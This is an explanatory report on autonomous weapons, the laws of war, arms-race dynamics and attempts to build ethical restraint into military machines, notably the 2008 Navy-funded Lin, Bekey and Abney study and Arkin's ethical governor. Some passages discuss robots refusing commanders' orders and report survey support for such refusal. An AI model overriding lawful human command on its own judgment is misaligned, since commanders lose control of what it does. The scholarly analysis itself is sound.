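# Defence establishments on robotic warfare, the AI arms race and ethically trained machines

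## What autonomous weapons, arms races and machine ethics are

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Since 2008, defence departments, their advisers and national commissions have argued over what happens as such weapons are used against more kinds of target. Their papers repeatedly raise the fears that a machine will attack the wrong people and that a rival state will build such machines first. Some of these institutions have also funded or called for software designed to keep the machines within the laws of war. This work is part of machine ethics, the attempt to make a machine's own behaviour conform to moral or legal rules. The largest of these institutions, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), has also used the name Department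 of War since September 2025.

### Who picks the target

A remotely operated drone has a pilot, who may sit thousands of kilometres away. The pilot watches the video, chooses the target and releases the missile, so the drone does not attack on its own.

A ship's close-in defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, needs little from its crew, who switch it on and can switch it off. Its radar detects an incoming object, its computer compares the object's speed and heading with a stored description of a threat, and the gun fires if they match. People often call such a weapon automated because it runs a fixed procedure for one narrow job.

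A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead. It circles over an area and then dives on a target. In many models, an operator picks the target through the camera. Some can select the target themselves, using software that compares sensor readings with a target profile, such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The munition dives when it finds a match. Whoever launched it knows what kind of object it will hit, but not which one, or exactly where or when.

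Most official definitions of "autonomous" cover the ship's gun as well as the munition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, counts close-in guns, certain loitering munitions and even landmines. It explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that in each of them a sensor reading triggers the force after a person's part in the decision has ended, with or without artificial intelligence. The US Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), leaves out mines but otherwise covers nearly the same weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2024) points out that the American categories depend on the operator's role in choosing targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The ship's gun is therefore autonomous in the sense used here, even though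 its computing is automated. It differs from the munition mostly in its setting. The gun shoots at missiles over open water, while the munition may hunt vehicles on roads that civilians also use.

These definitions depend mostly on target selection. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, calls selection the definitional core because it separates autonomous weapons from decision-support tools, which only inform a human choice, and from weapons sent at a target that a person has already chosen. The distinction is a fine one. Under the Pentagon's definitions, an operator who picks out one particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, so a homing missile fired at that formation is only "semi-autonomous". But if the operator picks only a model of tank, no target has been selected, and a missile that searches for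 any tank of that model is autonomous.

Small differences in wording also change which weapons a definition covers. Sari (2026) compares the American, Red Cross and United Nations wordings, all of which refer to weapons that select *and* engage targets. A bill in the US Congress uses "identify, select, or engage", which, read literally, would cover weapons that do only one of the three without a person.

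Military writers describe the human role in terms of "the loop", which generally means a decision-making process (DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). With a human in the loop, a person starts each attack, as the drone pilot does. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person, such as the sailor beside the gun, watches and can stop it. A loitering munition that picks its own targets has a human on the loop only while its radio link works.

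How much a person on the loop can do depends on how much time they have. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first shows on radar at 15 kilometres reaches the ship in 50 seconds. One sailor can perhaps check one such contact in that time, but nobody can check six at once, which is why navies accepted the automatic gun.

### What the law demands, and of whom

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to these weapons as to any other. Three of its principles govern each attack, and a further duty applies before a force adopts the weapon.

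Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. For some targets, this is a recognition problem. A warship or a military radar is a military objective by its nature and remains one, and the ICRC accepts that a weapon keyed to the sonar signature of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. Other objects qualify only through their use, which can change while their appearance stays the same. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), addressed to the UN group that discusses these weapons, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers before the strike lands.

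People are harder still to classify. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one may produce much the same sensor readings. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses protection during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is to make money. Governments also disagree about what a white flag means. In the position paper, the ICRC lists Belgium and France among the states that read it as surrender, and Canada and the United States among those that read it as a wish to talk. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violations, and it wants a treaty to ban them. Its own examples show that its case against weapons aimed at tanks and missiles is much weaker, and it asks only for limits on those.

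The rule of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software can help to estimate the harm by counting people or modelling a blast. It cannot determine the advantage from sensor data, because the value of destroying a bridge, for example, depends on what the commander plans to do next. There is also no standard formula for weighing harm against advantage. A commander could set a maximum number of expected civilian casualties for the machine to apply to each strike, but the commander would be making the proportionality judgment in choosing that limit, and it may stop being defensible within hours.

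Precaution in attack is the duty to take feasible steps to spare civilians. Attackers must verify the target, choose the weapon and timing that do the least harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. These steps require both recognition and judgment. A machine might be better than a tired crew at checking a target again just before impact, but deciding whether to wait for nightfall takes judgment. The treaty text addresses some of these duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which the ICRC reads as meaning people.

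Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, since that is the last moment when a human can assess anything. If that is right, the person who switches the weapon on must be able to vouch for every strike it could make, anywhere in its area of operation, for as long as it stays active. A commander might be able to do that for a patch of empty sea over an hour, but nobody can do it for a large town over a week.

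Legal review is the duty to examine a new weapon before adopting it. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's directive also requires legal reviews. The lawyers who conduct these reviews rely on tests to learn how the weapon behaves. A weapon that keeps learning after activation undermines the review because it may no longer behave as it did when the lawyers examined it. The ICRC holds that such a weapon would likely be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful however carefully a commander used it. This is a serious obstacle to teaching a weapon ethics and letting it keep learning.

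### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is a competition in which states build weapons because they expect their rivals to do so. In an AI arms race, the weapons are military AI. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on the subject states without qualification that one is under way. This is hard to establish because the definition depends on motive. An army may buy target-recognition software because a rival has it or because it is short of soldiers, and an outside observer would see the same purchase in both cases.

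The security dilemma, as political scientists call it, underlies most arms races. A state that fears attack arms itself. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the new weapons are for defence, so it arms too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up poorer and no safer, though neither wanted a war. The dilemma is most severe when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones or check what weapons their rivals have.

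Limits on autonomous weapons are hard to verify, and each side has a reason to doubt that the other would keep to them in a war. Satellites can count warships, but they cannot show whether a drone waits for a person's approval before it attacks, since that may be a software setting that a technician can change in an afternoon. Approval takes time and needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam, so each side has a reason to suspect that the other will drop the requirement on the first day of a war. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the department would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, but might have to reconsider if authoritarian rivals did.

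### Where restraint can sit

Restraints on a weapon can be placed in the orders given to people, in the machine itself, or in the contract with the supplier.

Armed forces have long controlled the use of weapons through orders. They issue rules of engagement, which tell their troops when and how they may use force, and they decide who may operate a weapon and who is accountable for it. Deveraux (2026), a monograph on lethal autonomous weapons in the American forces, takes this approach, with a framework based on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

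Engineers can build restraint into a machine in two ways. They can write rules into its software, as in the ethical governor, a module that checks a proposed attack against rules and can block it. They can also train a system on examples until it tends to hold back in the right cases. Reviewers can read written rules, but these cover only the cases their writers foresaw. Trained behaviour may extend to unforeseen cases, but it cannot be read line by line. This report uses "ethically trained machine" broadly, to mean one with restraint built in by either method or both.

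Armed forces now buy AI models from commercial companies, so the supplier's contract matters. A company's usage policy sets contractual limits on what customers may do with its model. These limits are easy to confuse with what the company has trained the model to refuse, but that training shapes the model's output whatever the customer has signed.

An imagined strike shows how differently these work. An army wants to cut a supply road behind the enemy's front. A planner loads a loitering munition with the profile of a military lorry, sets it to search ten kilometres of road for up to forty minutes, and launches it. The enemy then jams the radio link. Twenty minutes later, a lorry matching the profile comes down the road, carrying thirty villagers under a canvas cover.

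Orders given before take-off could have prevented this. The rules of engagement might restrict such munitions to attacking tanks and radars, or to roads that observers have just confirmed are free of civilians, or they might forbid a launch where the enemy is jamming. Once the munition has taken off and lost its communications link, it can't receive new orders.

A written rule could still stop the attack. "Break off if the link drops" would end the flight early enough to spare the villagers, but twenty minutes too early for the army's purposes. "Do not strike a vehicle carrying civilians" is the better rule, but it would not help here because the canvas hides them from the camera. A system trained on thousands of images might do better by using indirect signs, such as mattresses on the roof or a slow drive away from the front. It might also miss those signs, and an enemy who learned that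 it relied on them would put mattresses on ammunition lorries.

The contract would have applied first, months before the flight. If the company that makes the recognition software forbids its use in weapons that attack without a person's approval, and the army complies, the munition never flies in this mode with that software. But the army could breach the terms, negotiate their removal or buy from another supplier.

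Of the three, only restraint in the machine can respond to the lorry itself once the link is lost. That is the best argument for machine ethics in weapons. But the judgments described above are also hardest to make then, because the machine has poor information and no one to ask.

### Appropriate judgment or meaningful control

Two rival phrases are used to describe how much the human has to do. The American standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each strike and can exercise that judgment hours earlier, when choosing the weapon, area and time. What counts as appropriate varies with the weapon. The standard is flexible enough to allow the ship's gun without a special exception, but by itself it rules out very little.

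Many states and campaigners want meaningful human control instead, and DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon should adopt it. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control and on those that target people, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. The phrase "meaningful human control" has no agreed definition, but the word "control" matters because it implies some continuing influence over the result, whereas a person can exercise judgment and then lose all influence over what follows. The ICRC lists conditions that would make the phrase more specific, and a ship's gun at sea could meet them. They include limits on the type of target and on how long and how widely the weapon operates, a bar on using it where civilians are present, and supervision by someone able to intervene in time.

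Governments know that the wording matters. When the UN expert group settled on "control and human judgment" in September 2026, Turkey stated for the record that the phrase should not be read as requiring constant direct human control over a weapon, according to the United Nations transcript.

The two camps would disagree about the munition over the supply road. An American reviewer could find that its planner exercised an appropriate level of judgment by choosing the target profile, the stretch of road and the forty minutes, provided the planner had good reason to think the road was clear. The flight fails two of the ICRC's conditions, because lorries are not military by nature and nobody could call the munition back once the jamming began.

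## The 2008 US Navy report and its proposed warrior code

Once the munition lost its radio link, only a built-in safeguard could have stopped it from hitting the lorry on the supply road. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008) was one of the first dedicated studies of what such a safeguard might be. Two philosophers and a roboticist at California Polytechnic State University wrote it with money from the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy. The report, which they called preliminary, surveys problems and design ideas. They did not build or test any of the designs.

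### Why the Navy paid for it

Lin and colleagues present the study as filling a gap, since the Pentagon's 2007–2032 roadmap for unmanned systems did not contain the word "ethics". They feared that if the armed forces waited for something to go wrong, the public would turn against military robots as it had against genetically modified food, and research would stall. They say they wanted to guide that research without delaying it.

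Congress had added to the hurry. According to Lin and colleagues, a defence authorisation act of 2000 required that one-third of operational deep-strike aircraft be unmanned by 2010, and one-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The vehicles did not have to be autonomous, so a tank driven by remote control would presumably have counted. Lin and colleagues worried that the deadlines would push designers to field poorly tested software, and that early machines without ethical controls would make fatal mistakes.

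Most of the robots then in service were semi-autonomous at best, and soldiers fired the armed ones from a safe distance. The Phalanx gun was an exception, as was a South Korean sentry gun in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. The sentry gun had a mode that let it fire by itself, on the presumption that anyone who entered the zone was an enemy.

There was also a moral reason to want such machines. Lin and colleagues cite a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's Office. Fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines thought that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, about 10% reported mistreating one when it wasn't necessary, and fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behaviour. Lin and colleagues drew from this the standard used throughout the study, that a robot need not be perfectly ethical, only better than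 soldiers at staying within the law. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the survey asked mostly about attitudes and misconduct. It did not measure how often soldiers shoot the wrong person, which a robot would also have to do less often.

### What could go wrong

Lin and colleagues consider the common assumption that a robot does only what someone has programmed it to do badly out of date. Teams write large programs that run to millions of lines, and no team member knows the whole program. Its parts may interact in ways that nobody has tested, so nobody can be certain what a given command will do. Learning makes prediction even harder. Engineers let a robot learn because they can't foresee every situation, and if they could predict what it would learn, they would program that in.

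The report's remedy is long testing, first in places without people and then in stages, with civilians nearby only at the end. It would accept deployment once a robot's mistakes were on average no worse than a typical soldier's. The report says in one chapter that such testing should relieve most of the main worries, but concedes in the next that it is difficult, if not impossible, to certify any robot as free of errors, because a test range differs from a battlefield. It calls this the first-generation problem, meaning that nobody will know exactly which errors a robot makes until it has made them. The two statements are compatible if a robot only has to do no worse than a soldier, but then the first civilians to encounter it risk being harmed by errors that testing missed.

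Lin and colleagues cite earlier failures of automated systems. In October 2007 a semi-autonomous cannon malfunctioned in South Africa, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14. In April 2008 reports came from Iraq that the military had grounded several SWORDS units, small tracked robots armed with machine guns. According to early accounts, the robots had pointed their guns at friendly soldiers without a command. Later reports were that this had not happened, though the robots had malfunctioned in development and testing. Lin and colleagues mention no casualties in that case and concede that the full story had not come out. They also cite several drone crashes, including some involving the Sri Lankan air force and the US Border Patrol, and the North American blackout of 2003, in which one fallen tree set off a chain of automatic shutdowns too fast for anyone to stop.

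The report takes the two gun stories from journalists and gives no cause for the South African deaths beyond a malfunction. The cases are good evidence that armed machines break, but they only weakly support the need for moral software, because a fault that makes a gun fire is not an error of judgement.

Discrimination, the report's word for distinction, is closer to a problem of judgment. Insurgents pose as civilians, and a wounded soldier may no longer be a lawful target. Lin and colleagues imagine a robot entering a building known to harbour terrorists just as a girl runs towards the robot after a ball. A soldier full of adrenaline might shoot her, but they think a robot would be less likely to because it has no fear. That helps only if the software can tell a girl from an attacker. Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist they cite, doubted that it could, and gave the example of a child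 pointing an ice-cream cone at a patrol robot.

The cone also undermines a proposal by John Canning of the Naval Surface Warfare Center for robots to target only weapons, never the people holding them. Another workaround is to confine robots to "kill boxes", zones of heavy fighting from which civilians have presumably fled. This could work, but the restraint is in the orders rather than the machine, and it depends on whoever draws the box being right that civilians have left.

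If a robot kills unlawfully, somebody should answer for it, and the candidates range from the designer, the procurement officer and the field commander to the president, or even the robot. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued in 2007 that none of them could fairly be blamed, and that using such robots was therefore immoral. Lin and colleagues answer with what they call a "slave morality". People set the robot's goals, and the robot may choose how to pursue them and even learn better ways, but the laws of war are in a part of the program that learning cannot change. The robot is then a tool, and military law already holds officers responsible for the tools they choose. If a programmer or manufacturer caused a fault that the officer did not know about, they are to blame instead.

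This works for simple cases, but it is hard to reconcile with the report's claim that a robot with the laws built in would refuse an unlawful order, which the report counts as an advantage over soldiers. Elsewhere the report states that a properly programmed robot could disobey only by mistake. Both claims can hold only if the program ranks the law above the commander's orders. The report describes a case where the two conflict. A commander orders an attack on a house that harbours insurgents, but the robot's sensors detect many children inside and it does not fire. The robot may have better information, while the officer has, as far as he knows, given a legitimate order. The report raises the questions of who should prevail and who is responsible for what happens next, but leaves both open.

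Robots might also make wars easier to start. Sparrow, Sharkey and the philosopher Peter Asaro had all argued that leaders who expect few casualties on their own side will choose war more casually. Lin and colleagues reply that the conditions for a just war, such as self-defence and last resort, stay the same whatever the weapons. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, which was about what leaders will do. Their better reply is that the same argument would also count against body armour and battlefield medicine. They add that overwhelming force might deter war altogether, but concede that it might instead spark an arms race.

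The report discusses the arms race mainly as a problem of proliferation. New weapons give their inventor a lead that shrinks as other nations catch up, and an enemy can capture a ground robot intact more easily than an aircraft. A country that gave up such robots alone would only handicap itself, so the report calls the rush to build them "understandable and irresistible". It considers the argument that the United States should go first because it would gain leverage to stop the spread and because it occupies the higher moral ground. It objects that every nation thinks the same of its own morality. The report concludes that the problem probably needs new treaties, but doesn't specify what they should contain.

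### Three ways to build a moral machine

A robot with a narrow job may not need moral software if its designers can foresee every situation and settle the right responses in advance. Lin and colleagues call such a machine "operationally moral". They expect more autonomous robots, in less predictable places, to need a "functional" morality, meaning some ability to assess moral considerations themselves. Their account of how to supply it draws heavily on *Moral Machines*, a book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen.

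The top-down approach turns an ethical theory into an algorithm. The theory may consist of duties, like the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, but the first of those laws forbids a robot to injure a human being, which makes it useless for a weapon. Even with better rules, the robot would have to recognise when each one applies, and it could mistake a surgeon holding a knife over a fallen fighter for a murderer. The theory may instead require the robot to choose the option with the best consequences. Nobody can forecast consequences far enough ahead to do this, and the robot might not finish its calculation in time. It might also conclude that it should kill one innocent person to prevent a riot. Lin and colleagues object more generally that top-down principles are either so vague that people can dispute what they require, or so rigid that they give the wrong answer in cases their writers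 did not imagine.

In the bottom-up approach, a robot develops moral dispositions without written moral rules, roughly as a child does, by trying things while its trainers reward good behaviour. Lin and colleagues object that learning works best when there is one clear goal, whereas a combat robot has to destroy a target, spare bystanders and perhaps avoid capture, all on incomplete information. In a new situation, it can draw only on its own experience. Neural networks, the most promising technique they discuss, also provide no reasons for their actions. Lin and colleagues also judge the learning methods of 2008 too crude for a moral education, but their other objections don't depend on the state of the technology.

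The report therefore favours a hybrid of some fixed rules and a good deal of learning, which in its view is how people acquire morals. It bases this approach on virtue ethics, the Aristotelian tradition that focuses on an agent's character and holds that character develops through practice. Designers could train good habits into a robot from the bottom up, then use a list of virtues from the top down to check and explain its actions.

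Virtues also depend on a role. Good eyesight is a virtue in a rifleman, and a soldier needs different virtues from an auditor. Lin and colleagues therefore prefer a soldier's virtues to general morality. A robot trained to be kind to everyone could not fight, and they want one that is "fierce towards its enemies, helpful to its allies" and reliable in telling them apart. Building the virtues for one role is also a smaller task than building a whole morality. For the foreseeable future, they recommend giving a robot a "virtuous partial character" and taking care that the robot only enters situations in which that character is good enough.

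The report also notes difficulties with this approach. An engineer would have to represent a virtue in code, decide which virtue a situation calls for, and settle whether the machine needs something like emotions. One of the report's own examples raises a further difficulty. It notes that lacking a conscience might be a virtue in a hitman, judged only by his role, and avoids this conclusion by requiring that a true virtue also serve human flourishing overall. But that requirement brings general morality back in, so a soldier's role alone does not determine when the soldier should hold back.

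The hybrid approach also needs a ranking for when rules and learning conflict. In the report's answer to Sparrow, the laws of war are fixed and learning cannot change them, so the rules take priority. When those rules fit a situation badly, such a robot has the same weakness as one built by the top-down approach.

### The code in the report and in the newspapers

Lin and colleagues use the phrase "warrior code of ethics" in their concluding chapter, first in explaining the virtues of an ideal fighter, and then in recommending that someone work out what such a code would entail if designers take the virtue-ethics approach. They list no articles of the code. The Navy had paid for the study as academic advice and had not adopted it as policy, but press accounts in 2009 presented it as a Navy warning that killer robots must learn a warrior code.

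Lin, Bekey and Abney discuss robots running amok, but they blame films such as *Terminator* for much of the public's fear and regard robots that evolve beyond their programming as a distant prospect. They worry more about hacking, and see no need for a moratorium on research. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009), a shorter version they published in an academic volume, repeats the congressional targets and the accidents but opens with the "tremendous advantages" of war robots.

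For the near term, Lin and colleagues recommend something simpler than a warrior code. Until someone can build a virtuous robot, they say, programmers should make robots obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement for their mission, as a stand-in for a full morality. Lawyers have already written these rules down, and using them avoids arguments over whose ethics to install. Lin and colleagues admit that this is "much easier said than done".

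The report first describes proportionality as using no more force than the goal requires, and says it is easy to imagine robots doing this as well as people. Choosing a shell over a nuclear bomb to clear a hillside is an easy case. The report later expresses much less certainty about the legal rule, which requires weighing military advantage against civilian harm, for example when killing one high-ranking combatant would also kill five civilians. It says that a robot may need a specific number to make such a decision, and that nobody has supplied one.

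### Lucas's reply

In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (2013), George Lucas argues that the whole discussion of moral machines has gone wrong. He was a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, and Lin and colleagues thank him in their preface. "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical," he writes. In his view, they need to be safe and reliable, and their programming should conform to international law and the rules of engagement. He says engineers should turn the main ethical concerns into design specifications and, if they can't meet them, stop until they can.

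Lucas proposes a test, which he names after Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who was designing such software for the US Army. An autonomous system passes if it demonstrably does as well as people, or better, at similar tasks in similar circumstances. The test covers only behaviour, so it does not matter whether anything like moral reasoning goes on inside the machine. Lucas regards computer models of such reasoning as speculative. He also thinks that responsibility needs no new theory, because existing law can be used against people who design, make or use a machine recklessly.

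Much of this agrees with the Navy study. Lin and colleagues also want legal compliance first, measure robots against soldiers, and think it may be immoral to deploy a robot that fails its tests. The dispute is over whether a machine will ever need more than that.

Lucas has the stronger argument on distinction, at least for military equipment. A weapon that has to recognise a type of submarine needs good sonar and software, and it is hard to see what a virtue would add.

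Proportionality is a harder test for him. Suppose a robot finds an enemy mortar on the roof of a block of flats and estimates that a strike would kill four civilians on the floor below. If the commander has set a limit of two expected civilian deaths, the robot compares the numbers and holds its fire. It has to estimate well, but it only needs to be reliable, because the commander has already decided how many civilian deaths the target would justify.

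Now suppose the robot has no fixed limit on civilian deaths and is instructed to strike unless the civilian harm would be excessive. Four deaths may be excessive if the mortar is firing into an empty field, but not if it is about to hit a bridge carrying several hundred soldiers, so the engineer has no figure to write into the specification. To comply with the law, the robot must judge the case as a reasonable commander would, which we would call a moral judgment if a person made it.

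Lucas could answer that his test still applies because it compares behaviour with behaviour, but the test needs a benchmark. After a mistaken shooting, investigators can often establish whether the dead man was a fighter, but they cannot establish in the same way that four deaths were too many. The testers would have to ask people. If six out of ten experienced commanders would fire at the mortar, a robot that fires matches the majority view but is not necessarily right. An engineer who wanted to pass such a test would probably collect thousands of these verdicts and train the software on them, within fixed legal rules. That is very nearly the hybrid that Lin and colleagues proposed.

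So the two positions differ widely on a machine that only recognises targets, but are close on one that must weigh lives. Lucas can remain consistent by following his own advice to stop where engineers cannot meet the standard. Followed strictly, that advice leaves proportionality to the commander, who sets the limits before launch. Lin and colleagues reach a similar position for the short term, with robots of partial character used in situations chosen to suit them. But they wanted the armed forces to plan for the virtuous robot in the long term, while Lucas saw no military need for one.

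## The ethical governor, a design funded by the US Army

In 2006 Ronald Arkin, the roboticist after whom Lucas named his test, began work on a machine that would obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement for its mission. Lin and colleagues later recommended this kind of machine for the near term. Arkin directed a robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and the US Army Research Office funded his work. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that the grant was $300,000 over three years, far less than he had received for any earlier defence project. Arkin told the magazine that the size of the grant might reflect the Pentagon's level of interest in the subject.

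Arkin proposed to survey opinion on lethal robots and to build an artificial "conscience" for one. The main part of this conscience is the ethical governor, which checks each attack proposed by the program that chooses the robot's actions before it reaches the hardware that would carry it out. He took the name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

### Why robots might keep the law better

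Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually behave better in battle than soldiers do, and that this would save civilian lives. He does not claim that they would behave perfectly. His argument has three premises: armies will use autonomous robots in any case, soldiers often break the laws of war, and robots could break them less often.

Arkin bases his premise that robots are coming partly on the persistence of war, which he supports with quotations from Clausewitz, Kant, Einstein and Freud. In a later lecture, *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2014), he adds that weapons such as the Phalanx already fire by themselves and that people have less time to decide as combat speeds up. He also concedes that a treaty could stop the trend. The premise is therefore no argument against a ban, because it assumes that states will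 not agree on one. But if robots would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, that would be a reason to build them even if they were not inevitable, so most of his argument depends on that comparison.

Arkin expects robots to win that comparison for several reasons. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first. It feels no anger. Its sensors may one day be much better than human eyes and ears, and it can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their crimes, and they might commit fewer if they knew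 it was watching.

The argument about self-protection is the strongest because it doesn't depend on new technology. But it applies equally to a remotely piloted drone, whose pilot is in no danger, so it supports unmanned weapons in general rather than autonomous ones in particular. The arguments about sensors and speed compare a future robot with today's soldiers, and an army could give its soldiers some of the same sensors.

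The lack of emotion has a drawback, as Arkin's own evidence illustrates. He cites a US Army study from the Second World War in which only 15% of 400 men had fired at the enemy during an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. He treats this as a sign of how hard it is to train fighters. But reluctance to kill can also protect civilians, and a robot would lack it unless somebody programmed it in.

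### The Army's survey of troops in Iraq

Arkin's premise about soldiers depends heavily on a survey that Lin and colleagues also cited, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). An Army team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq between late August and early October 2006, and held focus groups. Earlier surveys in the series had not covered battlefield ethics. In the table, the figures on torture come from the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, and the others come from Arkin.

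| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Torture is acceptable to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture is acceptable to get important information from insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
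| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Across both services, 17% agreed with treating all non-combatants as insurgents. About 10% admitted mistreating non-combatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. Angry troops were about twice as likely as calm ones to behave unethically.

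Published figures from the survey differ on the share of soldiers who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 44%, while Arkin's figure implies 55%. Different handling of blank answers might explain the gap, but either number is disturbing.

Arkin also thinks it unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the laws of war amid the horrors of the battlefield, even with training. Warner and colleagues tested such training on an American infantry brigade in Iraq in the winter of 2007–08. Officers and sergeants led their own troops through 60 to 90 minutes of discussion, built around scenes from war films such as *Platoon*. Before the training, 13.6% of a sample of 397 soldiers said they had needlessly damaged or destroyed private property.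 About three months after it, 5.0% of a second sample of 421 said so. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

The study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers who had recently heard the right answers may have just repeated them. It still suggests that soldiers' conduct can be improved more easily than Arkin allows, and more cheaply than by building a robot. The study also found that frequent and intense combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, which supports Arkin, because a robot would not suffer from that strain.

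### What people thought of lethal robots

For the Army's opinion survey, reported in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (2007), Moshkina and Arkin put a questionnaire online and publicised it through robotics newsletters, conferences, discussion groups and magazines such as *The Economist*. They also wrote to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 replied. Of the 430 people who gave usable responses, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap. The remaining 116 had none of these backgrounds and counted as the general public.

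The questions compared a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and an autonomous robot. Averaged over six roles, 85% of respondents accepted the soldier, 73% the controlled robot and 51% the autonomous one. When the questions mentioned taking human life, the figures fell to 68%, 56% and 33%. Acceptance also depended heavily on the role, with 85% accepting an autonomous robot for reconnaissance but only 30% for crowd control. Policymakers were the most accepting group and the general public the least.

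Of the respondents, 66% wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 59% thought it would be appropriate for a robot to refuse an unethical order. If an autonomous robot made a lethal mistake, 77% would hold senior military authorities significantly responsible, 71% the designer and 41% the robot itself. Sparrow, Sharkey and Asaro had objected that robots would make wars easier to start, and 69% of respondents agreed that they would.

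The respondents chose to take part, so these percentages do not represent any army or public. The typical respondent was a young American or western European man with a positive attitude to technology, and only 11% were women. Moshkina and Arkin acknowledge the problem and apply statistical tests only to the roboticists, whom they think they sampled best. If the preference for higher standards is widespread, though, it is awkward for Arkin, because a robot could behave better than soldiers who often break the law and still fall well short of what the law requires.

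### How the governor works

Arkin and his students wrote the governor's rules as short records. Each contains a logical condition, the rule's source, a plain description for the operator, and a setting that turns the rule on or off for a mission. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in a long-term store, and changing them requires two people's permission. The rules of engagement go into a short-term store before each mission. One prohibition in the prototype applies when the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark.

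When the control program proposes an attack, the governor first converts sensor readings and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". The robot's perception software must also label the target, for example as a combatant, and attach a certainty to the label, written λ. Somebody sets the minimum certainty, τ, before the mission. The governor allows the attack only if all of the following hold:

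1. The robot has authority to use lethal force, there is a military necessity, and a person has accepted responsibility.
2. The target's label is certain enough, so λ ≥ τ.
3. No active prohibition applies.
4. At least one active obligation applies, such as an order to attack enemy convoys.
5. Some combination of weapon and release point keeps the expected collateral damage within the limit for that target.

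If any condition fails, the robot does not fire. The governor alerts the operator and passes the reason to the planning software, which can try something else.

The robot may attack only when a rule obliges it to, which makes it more restrained than a soldier, who may attack a lawful target without a specific order. If the rule writers forget to include a type of target, the robot will not attack it. But if they forget a prohibition, little stops the robot from attacking under a broad obligation such as "attack enemy convoys".

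The limit on collateral damage depends on the target's military necessity, which people rate from 1 to 5. The governor permits no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. Arkin's team made up these limits for the demonstration.

The architecture also has a component that acts after an error. Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the Army, calls it an ethical adaptor and bases it on a psychological model of guilt. If an attack does more harm than the robot estimated, a number representing guilt goes up, and as it rises the robot loses the use of its more destructive weapons. The number is a safety setting, and the design does not require the robot to feel anything.

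*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype responsibility advisor that advises the operator, before the mission begins, of the responsibility that comes with sending out an armed robot. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that operators would also have two overrides during the mission. One, like a red button, would stop the robot from shooting. The other would make it attack after it had refused, but only once the advisor had explained the refusal and two people had signed off. Military lawyers would then receive a message so they could review the decision.

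### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

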